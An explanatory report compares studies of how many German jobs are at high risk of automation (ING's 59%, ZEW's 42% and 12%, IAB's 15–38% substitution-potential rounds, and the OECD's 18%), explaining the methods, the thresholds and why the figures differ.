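# How many German jobs are at high risk of automation? Britta Matthes's occupation-based estimates compared with the ZEW and OECD job-level studies

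## The studies and the figures they gave for Germany

Studies of automation potential estimate how much of today's work computers and computer-controlled machines could do. Economists have published several for Germany since 2015, each best known for a single percentage, usually described as the share of jobs at high risk. Those percentages range from 12% to 59%. Four of the six main figures (12%, 15%, 42% and 59%) appeared between April and December 2015, so the spread must come from what the researchers measured and how, rather than from changes in technology or the German economy. All the studies estimated what is technically possible, not how many people would lose their jobs.

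Much of the confusion comes from the words *occupation*, *job* and *task*. An occupation is a type of work with a typical set of tasks, such as bookkeeping. A job is one person's position at one workplace, such as the bookkeeper's post at a particular haulage firm. A task is a single activity within a job, such as entering an invoice or phoning a customer who hasn't paid it. Two bookkeepers have the same occupation, but one may spend half the week on the phone and the other none of it. English-language writing on automation often uses "job" for both the occupation and the individual post, which obscures the distinction that separates some of these studies.

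### Frey and Osborne's scores for American occupations

Nearly all the German figures trace back to an estimate for the United States. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Maike Osborne set out to score every American occupation by how susceptible it was to computerisation, using a method that draws on both their fields.

Frey and Osborne began with O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes 903 occupations through standardised ratings and written lists of tasks. They merged some of these to fit the official employment statistics, which left 702. Working with machine-learning researchers and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each occupation by hand as 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable). They labelled only the occupations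 they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 only if state-of-the-art equipment could perform *all* its tasks, provided that someone could specify them well enough and that plenty of data were available.

That left 632 without a label. To reach them, Frey and Osborne picked out what they called engineering bottlenecks, the kinds of task they expected to stay hard to automate, and found nine O\*NET variables to represent them:

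- for perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions;
- for creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
- for social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

A statistical model (a Gaussian process classifier, which can fit curved relationships as well as straight ones) learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine variables went together with the labels. For any occupation it produces a number *f*, and a logistic curve turns *f* into a probability:

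P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 corresponds to 50%, and an *f* of about 0.85 to 70%. To check the model, the two trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random guessing, it scored 0.894, compared with 0.827 for a simpler linear model.

This is a good result, but it shows only that the hand labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine variables. It doesn't show whether the labels were right, because the model could only be compared with more labels from the same people. Frey and Osborne treated their labels as error-prone, so they let the model score all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had already judged. They called the result the probability of computerisation. In *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland*,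 Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015) of the ZEW, an economic research centre in Mannheim, interpret the score more narrowly, as the likelihood that the experts would class an occupation as automatable. The narrower reading seems safer, since the model learned only from expert labels. This report uses "automation probability" in that sense from here on.

Frey and Osborne grouped occupations into three bands, with cutoffs at scores of 30% and 70%, and added up the employment in each. About 33% of American employment fell in the low band, 19% in the middle band and 47% in the high band. The 47% is the high-risk share. It includes everyone in an occupation that scored above 70%, but no one in an occupation that scored 69%. Bookkeeping clerks scored 98%, so the high-risk share includes every bookkeeping clerk in the United States.

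Frey and Osborne wrote that these occupations were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". That horizon is slightly at odds with the labelling, which was about equipment that already existed. They also said they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, and they left wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance out of the calculation.

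### Two transfers to Germany: 59% and 42%

The quickest way to get a figure for Germany is to assume that each German occupation has the same score as its American counterpart, then count how many Germans work in it. This is an occupation-based transfer. Two teams published one in April 2015, and their figures differed by 17 percentage points.

Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk, economists at the bank ING-DiBa, published the 59% estimate in *Die Roboter kommen*. American and German statisticians classify occupations differently, so Brzeski and Burk converted the American scores into the international classification and then into the German one, averaging the scores when several codes matched one occupation. This gave them scores for 369 German occupations with 30.9 million employees, about 81% of everyone in regular or marginal employment. They estimated that 18.3 million of those jobs, or 59%,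 were at risk.

ING reached 18.3 million by multiplying the number of employees in each occupation by the occupation's score. Germany had 340,000 specialist bookkeepers with a score of 98%, so ING added about 330,000 bookkeeping positions to the total. Medical and dental assistants, together with two smaller groups, came to 640,000 people with a score of only 42%. ING still counted 270,000 of them as endangered, although none of the 640,000 would be at high risk under Frey and Osborne's rule.

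So the 59% is an average score, weighted by employment, and does not depend on the 70% threshold. A country where every occupation scored 59% would get the same figure but have no high-risk workers. The average is meaningful, but newspaper readers were bound to compare it with the American 47%, which is the share of workers above the threshold. Brzeski and Burk also gave no date. They wrote that machines could replace positions gradually over time.

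The 42% figure does use the high-risk threshold. Bonin and colleagues calculated it for the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs as the first step of a longer analysis. They ran into the same mismatch of classifications, and had to handle it more carefully because they were counting people above a threshold. If a German occupation matches two American ones with scores of 95% and 35%, using the midpoint of 65% puts nobody in the occupation at high risk. Bonin and colleagues instead spread the employees evenly over the matching American occupations, which in this example puts half of them above the threshold. They tried both methods on American data, and spreading the employees evenly blurred the result less.

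They also recalculated the American share with employment data directly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and got 49% where Frey and Osborne had 47%. The fair comparison is therefore 42% for Germany with 49% for the United States. The lower German figure is mildly surprising, because Germany has more office and craft workers and fewer managers and professionals, which gave Bonin and colleagues reason to expect a higher one. They called the differences between the two countries small, and warned that the even spread could itself introduce some error.

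### The estimates of 12%, 15% and 18%

Britta Matthes headed the research group on occupational labour markets at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of the German Federal Employment Agency, when her estimate came out in December 2015. Her co-author Katharina Dengler was a researcher in the same group. The economics index RePEc now lists Matthes's co-author on their full report, *Folgen der Digitalisierung für die Arbeitswelt* (2015), as Katharina Grienberger.

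Dengler and Matthes based their estimates on BERUFENET, the Employment Agency's expert database of German occupations, rather than on Frey and Osborne's American scores. For each occupation they calculated a substitution potential (*Substituierbarkeitspotenzial*), the share of its core requirements that computers or computer-controlled machines could already fulfil. Core requirements are the activities and skills indispensable to the occupation. According to *In kaum einem Beruf ist der Mensch vollständig ersetzbar*, the short brief that accompanied their report, about 4.4 million people, 15% of employees subject to social insurance, worked in occupations where that share was above 70%. Dengler and Matthes took the 70% threshold from Frey and Osborne but applied it to a different measure, the proportion of tasks that the technology of the day could do.

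The remaining figures are job-level estimates, in which the authors predict an automation probability for each worker in a survey from that worker's own answers. The survey is PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks people in many countries what they do at work and how often. Bonin and colleagues used this method as the second step in the same report as the 42%, and got 12% for Germany and 9% for the United States. A year later two of the three, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, extended the method to 21 countries with Melanie Arntz, also of the ZEW. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn 2016) again gives 12% for Germany, which tied with Austria for the highest share; Korea and Estonia had the lowest, at 6%. The second 12% adds little independent support to the first, because the two studies used the same survey and approach and shared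 two authors.

The 18% comes from another OECD working paper, *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini. They also scored individual jobs from PIAAC, but with a finer classification of occupations and bottlenecks closer to those of the original expert discussion. They covered 32 countries and, as Fortune (2018) reported, counted a job as highly automatable if its chance of automation was at least 70%. The country note to the OECD's *The Future of Work* (2019) gives the German figure as 18.4% and lists a further 35.8% of jobs, with a chance between 50% and 70%, under significant change. The OECD's *Germany needs a more coherent continuing education and training system* (2021) gives both figures rounded, and a period of 15 years for the significant change.

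| Study | Year | Unit scored | Data | What the 70% line refers to | Time horizon | High-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ING | 2015 | Occupation | Frey and Osborne's scores; German employment statistics | No line: the figure is an average score | Open | 59% (not a true high-risk share) |
| Bonin and colleagues, occupation-based transfer | 2015 | Occupation | Frey and Osborne's scores; German employment statistics | Automation probability of the occupation | Frey and Osborne's: perhaps a decade or two | 42% |
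| Bonin and colleagues, job-level estimate | 2015 | Job | Frey and Osborne's scores; PIAAC | Automation probability of the job | Frey and Osborne's: perhaps a decade or two | 12% |
| Dengler and Matthes | 2015 | Occupation | BERUFENET; German employment statistics | Share of core requirements that computers could fulfil | Present technology (2013 data) | 15% |
| Arntz and colleagues | 2016 | Job | Frey and Osborne's scores; PIAAC | Automation probability of the job | Frey and Osborne's: perhaps a decade or two | 12% |
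| Nedelkoska and Quintini | 2018 | Job | Frey and Osborne's expert assessment; PIAAC | Automation probability of the job | Builds on Frey and Osborne's assessment | About 18% |

### Two meanings of "task-based"

Arntz and colleagues call studies that directly transfer Frey and Osborne's scores "occupation-based" and their own method "task-based". These labels work well enough for the 42% and the 12% but fit Dengler and Matthes badly, because they use the occupation as their unit and calculate each occupation's value by counting tasks. Citing Bonin and colleagues, they give the same reason for this as the ZEW study, that computers take over single tasks and hardly ever whole occupations. Frey and Osborne's labellers also read lists of tasks.

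Dengler and Matthes count the tasks typical of an occupation, as the experts behind BERUFENET describe them, so every bookkeeper of the same kind gets the same score. The ZEW and OECD studies use the tasks each worker reports, so a bookkeeper who spends a lot of time persuading people will tend to get a lower score than a colleague who works alone with the ledgers.

Arntz and colleagues looked up bookkeeping clerks in an American survey with detailed occupational codes. Frey and Osborne had given the occupation a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of the clerks could do their work without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92%, and only 4% could work without either. These numbers make it hard to believe that one score describes everybody in an occupation. They don't prove that the other bookkeepers are safe, since a person can attend meetings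 and still spend most of the day on work a computer could do.

The ZEW study and Dengler and Matthes both use a 70% threshold for high risk, which adds to the confusion. European CEO's *German workers are most vulnerable to automation* wrongly reported that the ZEW study counts an occupation as high-risk if at least 70% of its tasks are automatable, which is close to Dengler and Matthes's rule. The ZEW researchers scored jobs, and their 70% is a probability that a model predicts from survey answers. A job can therefore cross their threshold without anyone having worked out what proportion of its tasks a machine could perform.

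## How Dengler and Matthes calculate substitution potential

Dengler and Matthes calculated the proportion of tasks that a machine could perform in each occupation known in Germany. They could do this because the Employment Agency's database, BERUFENET, already listed the requirements of each occupation. The database is mainly used for careers advice and job placement, and in 2013 it linked about 8,000 requirements to about 3,900 occupations. The requirements range from broad ones such as "warehouse work" to narrow ones such as making wax models of teeth. Experts working for the Agency use training regulations and job advertisements to decide which requirements are core to an occupation. Leber and Matthes (2018) explained to a Bundestag commission on vocational training, in *Berufe und berufliche Aus- und Weiterbildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt*, that the Agency updates the database every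 year.

### From a list of requirements to a percentage

Three coders independently judged whether a computer or computer-controlled machine could already meet each requirement by following programmable rules. They decided that this was true of sorting products and calculating, but not of managing and advising, which computers could help people with but not take over. Dengler (2019), in *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Berufen und Veränderbarkeit von Berufsbildern*, says the coders searched for an existing machine or algorithm that could do the whole activity automatically.

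These judgements give the substitution potential of each occupation:

Substitution potential = replaceable core requirements / all core requirements

Leber and Matthes used the warehouse and transport worker as their example. They listed seven tasks for the occupation:

| Task | Replaceable in 2013? | Replaceable in 2016? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Yes | Yes |
| Picking orders | Yes | Yes |
| Packing | Yes | Yes |
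| Warehouse work | Yes | Yes |
| Operating conveyors and transport equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Loading and unloading | No | Yes |
| Transport | No | No |

Five out of seven is 71%, and six out of seven is 86%. One changed code, for loading and unloading, adds 14 percentage points.

IAB lists six core tasks for shop assistants in 2016: advising customers, selling, pricing goods, working the till, settling accounts and packing. Four of them were replaceable (presumably all but advising and selling), which gives a substitution potential of 67%. A fifth would have raised it to 83% and put shop assistants in the high-risk group. Many occupations have similarly short lists, so their potential often changes in large steps.

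To estimate how many people are affected, IAB needs employment figures, which exist only for about 1,200 broader occupational categories. Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche (2026), in *Strukturwandel in Thüringen*, illustrate the calculation with typists in the 2022 data. Shorthand typists have two core requirements, office work and shorthand. Both are replaceable, so the occupation scores 100%. Audio typists have four core requirements. Office work and transcribing recordings are replaceable, but typing at up to 240 strokes a minute and typing at more than 240 are not, so audio typists score 50%. The category gets the simple average of the two scores, 75%, so all of its 42,172 employees are counted as above the 70% threshold, including the audio typists.

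This example also shows how much depends on the way BERUFENET divides up the work. Typing counts twice because the database lists two speeds. If it listed typing once, audio typists would score 67%. (It is also odd that software able to transcribe a recording should be unable to type.)

To calculate averages for larger groups, such as all skilled workers, Dengler and Matthes weighted each occupation by its number of employees. Without the weights, an occupation with a few hundred people would affect the average as much as one with a million.

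### Bus drivers, proofreaders and coal

The calculation is simple, and nearly all the judgement lies in coding tasks as replaceable or not. Dengler and Matthes counted a technology only if it was ready for regular production use in Germany. They gave bus drivers a potential of 0% in 2015 because the self-driving cars and lorries then on the road were only partly autonomous, ran as trials on particular routes, and couldn't respond properly to roadworks or accidents. They also excluded care robots because they weren't ready for regular use. In the next round, according to Dengler, driving a bus, car or lorry still counted as irreplaceable, but driving on rails did not. Frey and Osborne, who looked a decade or two ahead, gave lorry drivers a 79% probability of automation.

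Proofreaders scored 100%. The German occupation covers only checking spelling, grammar and typography, and people who also revise content and style are classed as editors. If a proofreader also fixes a muddled paragraph, the score doesn't count that work. Even on this narrow definition, 100% seems high for the software of 2013, which missed many mistakes that a careful reader would catch. The coders appear to have held proofreading software to a lower standard than self-driving cars.

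The coal-preparation mechanic also scored 100%, since machines could process, sieve and sort the coal. Dengler and Matthes nevertheless expected the occupation to survive, with its members spending more time controlling, monitoring, maintaining and repairing the automated plant. Once those activities became core requirements, the occupation's substitution potential would presumably fall, even with more machines at work. A score of 100% therefore means only that machines could meet all of an occupation's current core requirements.

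Only 20 of the roughly 1,200 occupations had a substitution potential of 100%, and they employed about 130,000 people, or 0.4% of the total. Another 170 occupations, with 2.4 million employees, had a potential of zero. These included teachers, orchestral conductors, hairdressers and geriatric nurses.

### The 2013 results and the 70% line

Dengler and Matthes expected the potential to fall as qualifications rose, but this was only partly true. The average was almost the same for unskilled occupations (46.0%) and skilled ones (45.4%), which normally require at least two years of vocational training. Their explanation is that unskilled helpers often do manual work that is hard to turn into an algorithm, while some of the skilled work in the same field follows clear rules. The potential dropped to 33.4% for specialists, who typically have a master craftsman's certificate, a technician's qualification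 or a bachelor's degree, and to 18.8% for experts with at least four years of university.

Differences between fields were larger. Substitution potential averaged more than 70% in manufacturing occupations, such as those making glass, plastics or paper, and about 65% in those building vehicles and machinery. It was below 50% in every other field.

Dengler and Matthes also published the number of employees in each ten-point band, which makes it possible to move the 70% line and count again:

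| Line drawn at | Employees above it | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.8 million | 40% |
| 60% | 6.9 million | 24% |
| 70% | 4.4 million | 15% |
| 80% | 1.8 million | 6% |
| 90% | 0.8 million | 3% |

Raising the cut-off from 70% to 80% reduces the share of employees at high risk from 15% to 6%, and lowering it to 60% increases the share to 24%. The share changes this much because many employees are close to the cut-off, with about 2.5 million in the band just below 70% and 2.6 million in the band just above. Nothing in the German data favours 70% over 60% or 80%. The 15% is a correct count, but it means little unless the cut-off is given with it.

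### The later rounds: 25%, 34% and 38%

IAB has repeated the calculation every three years, with new codings and updated lists of requirements. Dengler and Matthes reported a high-risk share of 25% for the technology of 2016 in *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Berufen* (2018) and 34% for that of 2019 in *Folgen des technologischen Wandels für den Arbeitsmarkt* (2021). Matthes, Katharina Grienberger (formerly Dengler) and Wiebke Paulus reported 38% in their brief on the 2022 round (IAB, 2024). The averages by skill level for 2019 come from IAB's *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale nach Anforderungsniveau* (2021).

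| Technology of | High-risk share | Employees above 70% | Unskilled | Skilled | Specialist | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 15% | 4.4 million | 46.0% | 45.4% | 33.4% | 18.8% |
| 2016 | 25% | 7.9 million | 58% | 54% | 40% | 24% |
| 2019 | 34% | 11.3 million | 58.9% | 58.1% | 44.6% | 26.1% |
| 2022 | 38% | 13.0 million | 57.1% | 61.6% | 49.7% | 35.8% |

So the high-risk share rose to two and a half times its earlier level in nine years. The typical occupation changed less. In Thuringia, Kropp and colleagues found that the average potential rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. The national bands for 2013 help explain the difference. That year, 7.4 million employees were in occupations with a potential between 50% and 70%, where one or two new codes could be enough to move everyone in the occupation above 70%.

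The kind of work affected also changed. Between 2013 and 2016, the potential rose most in unskilled occupations, by 12 percentage points, as mobile robots that can work alongside people came onto the market. Between 2019 and 2022, it rose most in expert occupations, by almost 10 points, which IAB attributes mainly to generative AI. The potential for software developers rose by about 30 points because the study's coders now classed programming as replaceable. For journalists it rose from 20% to 40%, and for dubbing actors it reached 100%. The potential for unskilled workers fell slightly in the last round because a revision of the official classification moved some occupations from skilled to unskilled.

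The decision to code programming as replaceable is somewhat doubtful. IAB's brief describes the software as still quite error-prone and dependent on good instructions from the user. In 2013 the coders did not count managing and advising as replaceable because computers could only assist with them. Software that a programmer has to instruct and correct is also only assisting. The coders either loosened their standard a little or assumed the software would improve.

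The 2022 codings are still the latest in use. Kropp and colleagues combined them with 2024 employment figures in 2026, as did IAB (2026) in a similar report on Saxony-Anhalt. Because the codings count only technology available in 2022, the 38% is probably too low for today's technology.

### New technology or changed occupations?

An occupation's substitution potential can change because machines become able to do more of the tasks on its list, or because the list changes. Dental technicians are an example of the first. BERUFENET listed the same seven core requirements for them in 2013 and 2022. In 2013 the coders thought machines could take over only one, making wax models. By 2022 they thought machines could take over six, all except implant work, which raised the potential from 14% to 86%. Dengler names 3D printing, which can produce dentures fitted to the individual patient, as one of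 the technologies that became ready for the market between 2013 and 2016.

The substitution potential of IT user-support specialists, by contrast, fell from 52% to 28% because the mix of occupations in the category changed. In 2013 the category contained two occupations, with potentials of 29% and 75%. By 2022 the one at 75% had left and newer support occupations had joined, all scoring between 27% and 30%. The potential of cemetery workers fell from 60% to 44% between 2019 and 2022 because trimming hedges and clearing snow became core requirements.

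Sometimes an occupation's task list changes because the work has adapted to technology. From 2013 to 2016, substitution potential fell only in health occupations and in IT and science, and the drop was slight in both. Nurses had less administrative work, which computers could do, and in IT, new tasks that machines couldn't handle took the place of ones they could. Dengler took this as evidence that a few occupations were keeping pace with technology while most were not.

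IAB reports that the overall rise in substitution potentials comes mainly from recoding tasks to reflect new technology, and less from changes to the task lists. The recoding affected occupations unevenly, and 2,234 of the 4,316 occupations listed in both 2019 and 2022 kept exactly the same potential.

People also change occupations, but this has little effect on the average. Kropp and colleagues recalculated the 2022 average for Thuringia as if every occupation had kept its old share of employment, and got 57.3%, which is 1.5 points above the actual 55.8%.

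None of this fully isolates technological progress, because the coders judge afresh in each round and a new code may partly reflect a change of mind about machines that already existed. Kropp and colleagues concede that individual codes are open to criticism but consider the results reliable overall. They found that recent changes in the substitution potentials fit well with a separate international measure of how AI affects occupations.

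### What the measure leaves out

BERUFENET doesn't record how long people spend on each activity, so IAB assumes that every core requirement takes the same amount of time. Suppose a shop assistant has six core tasks and spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week on two of them, advising customers and selling. Machines could do the other four, which fill 16 hours, or 40% of the working time, but IAB would put the potential at 67%. The assumption can make an estimate too high or too low, and these errors probably partly cancel out across 1,200 categories. For a single occupation near the 70% line, the error could easily determine whether the estimate is above or below it.

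The measure also ignores differences between people in the same occupation. Even a single requirement can cover different work. For example, Kropp and colleagues point out that "packing" may mean one thing for a confectionery technician and another for a docker. IAB's public website, the Job-Futuromat, lets visitors adjust the task list to match their own work and see how the potential changes. The national figures can't include such adjustments because the employment statistics record people's occupations but not their tasks.

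Because it relies on those statistics, the 15% covers only the 29.4 million employees subject to social insurance. It excludes the self-employed, civil servants and people whose only work is a marginal job. Pfahl and Unrau (2023) note in *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale nach Anforderungsniveau 2019* that the Agency does collect data on this last group. ING counted people in marginal jobs in its 59%. Many teachers in Germany are civil servants, and teaching scored zero, so adding civil servants might well have lowered the 15% a little.

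Finally, the calculation leaves out cost, law and customers' preferences. IBE (2025), an institute in Ludwigshafen, cites a Job-Futuromat score of 100% for bakers, but Dengler expected craft bakeries to survive as long as customers preferred their rolls to factory-made ones. IAB found in earlier work that occupations with higher potentials grew more slowly on average, but the link is loose. Unskilled warehouse workers in Thuringia already had a potential of 66% in 2013, and by 2024 the state had 5,700 more of them, the largest increase of any occupation there.

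## How the ZEW and OECD studies score individual jobs

Workers in the PIAAC survey report what they do in their jobs, so the ZEW and OECD studies can score people in the same occupation differently, whereas IAB treats them alike. But no expert has judged whether these workers' individual jobs could be automated, so the researchers had to infer this from Frey and Osborne's judgements about whole occupations.

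### From American occupations to German jobs

Bonin and colleagues began with the American workers in PIAAC because Frey and Osborne had scored 702 American occupations. But the PIAAC data give only a two-digit occupation code for each worker, and the international classification has just 43 groups at that level. One group contains lawyers, social scientists and people in cultural professions. Bonin and colleagues therefore gave each worker every score that fitted the worker's group. A worker with ten possible scores became ten records, each with a starting weight of one tenth.

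PIAAC respondents report how often they do various tasks, and the ZEW team converted their answers into shares of working time. For example, "less than once a week" became 1/7 and "less than once a month" became 1/30. The team then divided each value by the worker's total across all 25 tasks. Suppose someone does only three of the tasks, two every day and one less than once a week. If "every day" counts as 1, the total is 2 1/7, so each daily task gets about 47% of the time and the other task gets about 7%.

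These shares measure how often workers do a task, so a five-minute phone call every day counts as much as six hours a day at a machine. This is still more informative than IAB's assumption that every core requirement takes equally long, but neither method uses the actual hours spent on each task.

The next step was a regression, which estimates how the scores go together with the characteristics of workers and their jobs:

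y = β1·x1 + β2·x2 + … + βN·xN + ε

Here y is one of the worker's possible scores, the x's are the characteristics, each β is the estimated influence of one characteristic, and ε is random error. Because a score must be between 0% and 100%, Bonin and colleagues used a fractional regression, which passes the sum through a curve that stays within those limits. The characteristics include the task shares as well as sex, age, education, income, employer size and results in PIAAC's literacy and numeracy tests.

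The fitted equation predicts a single score for each worker. The researchers compared it with the worker's possible scores, gave more weight to the closer ones, and estimated the equation again. They repeated this until the weights stopped changing. Arntz and colleagues, who used the same procedure in 2016, give the formula for the weights:

weight of a possible score = f(prediction − that score) / sum of f(prediction − score) over all the worker's possible scores

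The function f is the standard normal density, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the equation predicts 80% for a worker whose possible scores are 90% and 20%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the differences are 0.1 and 0.6, so the weights move only from 50:50 to about 54:46, even though the prediction is much closer to 90%. Since two scores can't be more than 1 apart, the weights could never be more uneven than about 62:38, unless the researchers rescaled the differences first.

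Finally, Bonin and colleagues put the German workers' answers into the equation they had estimated from the American data. This assumes that the same mix of tasks is equally automatable in both countries. That is a weaker assumption than the one behind their 42% figure, that whole occupations are alike.

Scoring individual jobs this way put 12% of jobs in Germany and 9% in the United States at high risk. It produced fewer very high and very low scores than the occupation-based transfer. In Germany, the average score fell from 80% for workers with no more than primary education to 18% for those with a doctorate, and from 61% in the lowest-paid tenth to 20% in the highest-paid tenth.

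### How well tasks predict the scores

Bonin and colleagues checked two conditions that the reweighting needs to work well. First, enough workers must have possible scores that lie close together, so that the equation can be estimated reliably. The data met this condition, since nearly all the scores for teachers and health professionals were low and nearly all those for office clerks and assembly workers were high. Second, people in high-scoring occupations must do noticeably different tasks from people in low-scoring ones. These differences were too small for the method to improve the matching much, and Bonin and colleagues concluded that their data showed no clear relationship between tasks and automation probability.

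That result is awkward for a method that predicts one from the other. The ZEW team regarded it as a central finding, namely that people in the same occupation do quite different things, and that many people in supposedly endangered occupations also do tasks that are hard to automate. To support this, they calculated how much of the variation in each task could be explained by workers' two-digit occupational groups. 100% would mean that everyone in a group gave the same answer, and 0% that all groups had the same average.

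| Task | Explained by occupation, Germany | Explained by occupation, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Long physical work | 46.2% | 34.8% |
| Using hands or fingers | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| Presenting | 28.1% | 15.9% |
| Advising | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Exchanging information | 14.5% | 10.8% |
| Negotiating | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| Influencing people | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Planning one's own activities | 4.2% | 4.3% |

A German worker's occupation predicts fairly well whether they do physical work for long periods, but very poorly whether they have to influence other people. Occupation explains more in Germany than in the United States for 18 of the 25 tasks. German occupations may be more standardised, which would make scoring whole occupations a little less misleading there.

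The table probably exaggerates how much tasks differ between people in the same occupation. Its groups are so broad that any difference between a lawyer and a musician counts as variation within a group. So does any inconsistency in how people answer, for example if one person counts a chat in the corridor as exchanging information and another doesn't. The figures are convincing evidence that tasks vary within broad groups, but they can't show how much one bookkeeper's work differs from another's.

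The questionnaire may be another reason for the weak relationship. In Arntz and colleagues' American estimates, 19 of the 25 tasks lowered the predicted score. Only selling, using hands or fingers, and exchanging information clearly raised it. Bonin and colleagues had already noted that PIAAC mostly covers tasks that are hard for computers. It has no item for sorting or packing goods, two of the warehouse tasks that IAB coded as replaceable. A high predicted score therefore depends largely on which tasks the worker doesn't do.

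Oddly, exchanging information raises the score in the ZEW report's table of estimates, although the report's text says it goes with lower scores. The conversion into shares may explain the estimate. A worker who talks to colleagues every day but does few of the other listed tasks has a larger share for exchanging information than a manager who talks to colleagues just as often but also presents, plans and negotiates.

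### Twenty-one countries

Arntz and colleagues applied the American equation to 20 other OECD countries. On average, 9% of jobs scored above 70%. Germany's share was again 12%, and the mean score of its jobs was 43%, compared with 38% in the United States.

Arntz and colleagues used their figures for bookkeeping clerks and retail salespeople to explain the low shares. They took these figures from a separate survey, the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, because PIAAC's two-digit codes are too broad to identify either occupation.

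The bookkeepers are a better example of differences within an occupation than the salespeople, since 96% of the salespeople have group work or face-to-face contact, which makes them very similar. If contact with customers protects a job, Frey and Osborne's 92% was too high for nearly all salespeople, and a lower score for the occupation would have fixed most of the problem. The equation doesn't fix it very well because it was fitted to that 92% and similar scores. Of all 25 tasks, selling raises a worker's predicted score the most.

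Arntz and colleagues call their approach task-based, but personal characteristics also have a large effect on the scores. Their published coefficients allow a rough comparison, if the regression uses the usual logistic curve. If a worker with a score of 70% moves 5% of working time from using hands or fingers to influencing people, the score drops to about 64%. This is quite a big change of work, since the average American in the survey spent about 3% of the time influencing people. If a worker with a mid-level education scores 70%, a university graduate with the same tasks whose job requires a degree scores about 53%.

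One reason to include education is that it may stand in for tasks that PIAAC doesn't ask about. But including it means that two people who give identical answers about their work can end up on different sides of the 70% line, and that the differences between educational groups are partly built into the method. For countries with incomplete data, Arntz and colleagues re-estimated the equation without some of the variables. Leaving out either the type of pay or the test of problem-solving made little difference to the American results, but leaving out the type of pay together with the job's educational requirements changed them noticeably.

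Education also accounts for nearly all of the gap between Germany and the United States, where the high-risk share was 3.2 percentage points lower. Arntz and colleagues reweighted the German workers to match the American mix of education and found that this accounted for 3.1 of the 3.2 points. The mix of occupations accounted for only 1.2 points, and the mix of industries for none.

The German figure of 12% may be slightly too high because the equation treats qualifications as equivalent across countries. A German apprenticeship and an American high-school diploma both fall into the middle of its three educational categories, so a toolmaker with more than three years of training gets no more credit for education than someone who left an American high school at 18. If the training leads to less routine work, the task answers might reflect that, but tasks predicted the scores so weakly that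 the equation could easily miss it.

Arntz and colleagues also suggest that workplaces differ between countries. German jobs involved less communication than American or British ones, and countries where workers communicated more tended to have smaller shares of high-risk jobs. Countries that had invested heavily in information technology also had smaller shares. This may be because machines had already taken over some of the automatable work there, in which case a high share partly reflects automation that hasn't happened yet.

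As outside support for the German figure of 12%, they cite a representative survey for the Federal Ministry of Labour, in which 13% of employees thought it likely or very likely that machines would replace them in their jobs. The two figures are close, but this is weak evidence because employees answering such a question presumably also consider their employer's plans and finances, which the automation probability leaves out.

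### Back to the experts' labels

Nedelkoska and Quintini kept PIAAC but changed most of the rest of the method. They estimated their model on the Canadian sample, which has four-digit occupation codes. The international classification distinguishes 436 occupations at that level, ten times as many as the two-digit groups. Nedelkoska and Quintini explain in conference slides from 2019 that they could use these detailed codes to find the Canadian workers in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled by hand.

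Nedelkoska and Quintini gave each worker in a labelled occupation that occupation's label, so they no longer needed to assign a worker several possible scores and have an algorithm weigh them. They then estimated how the probability of being labelled automatable depended on the bottleneck tasks that workers reported, without using education, sex or income as predictors. They used the resulting model to predict a probability for individual jobs in all 32 countries.

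The ZEW researchers fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's scores, which already came from a model. Nedelkoska and Quintini avoided this extra layer of guesswork by fitting theirs directly to the labels. They also used only bottleneck tasks as predictors, which makes the scores easier to interpret because two people with the same answers about those tasks get the same score.

They could only approximate the bottlenecks. The PIAAC tasks that the ZEW team used include negotiating, influencing people and using hands or fingers, but not caring for others or working in cramped spaces. The data might therefore omit the task that most protects a nurse's job from automation. This may be why the slides warn that the model could overestimate the risk at the low end of the scale. Such an error would have little effect on the high-risk share unless it pushed jobs past 70%.

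Across the 32 countries, about 14% of jobs had a predicted probability of automation above 70%, equivalent to more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Another 32% were between 50% and 70%, according to an article from the American Academy in Berlin. Both shares were higher in Germany, at 18.4% and 35.8%, so more than half of German jobs had a predicted probability above 50%.

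Between the two OECD studies, the share of jobs at high risk rose from 12% to 18% in Germany and from 11% to about a third in Slovakia, but fell from 10% to 6% in Norway. Japan had one of the lower shares in 2016, at 7%, but Nedelkoska and Quintini placed it with Germany, Chile and eastern and southern Europe among the places where jobs were more automatable. Since both studies used PIAAC, these shifts must come mostly from the method, so Germany's rise is not good evidence of two years of technical progress.

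It is harder to say which change in the method mattered most. Nedelkoska and Quintini replaced the American sample with a Canadian one, the coarse codes with fine ones, Frey and Osborne's calculated scores with the original labels, and a long list of predictors with a short one. The finer codes and clear-cut labels probably made it easier to distinguish jobs with the model. In *The future of employment revisited*, Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) attribute the wide spread of such estimates mainly to the choice of model, which they examined in a case study with Austrian experts.

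Nedelkoska and Quintini argue that their approach stays closer to the original expert assessment than other international estimates do. That seems correct, and it is an advantage if the experts judged accurately. But Bonin and colleagues thought that experts typically overestimate what technology can do. If so, a model that stays closer to the experts' assessment also reproduces more of their overestimate.

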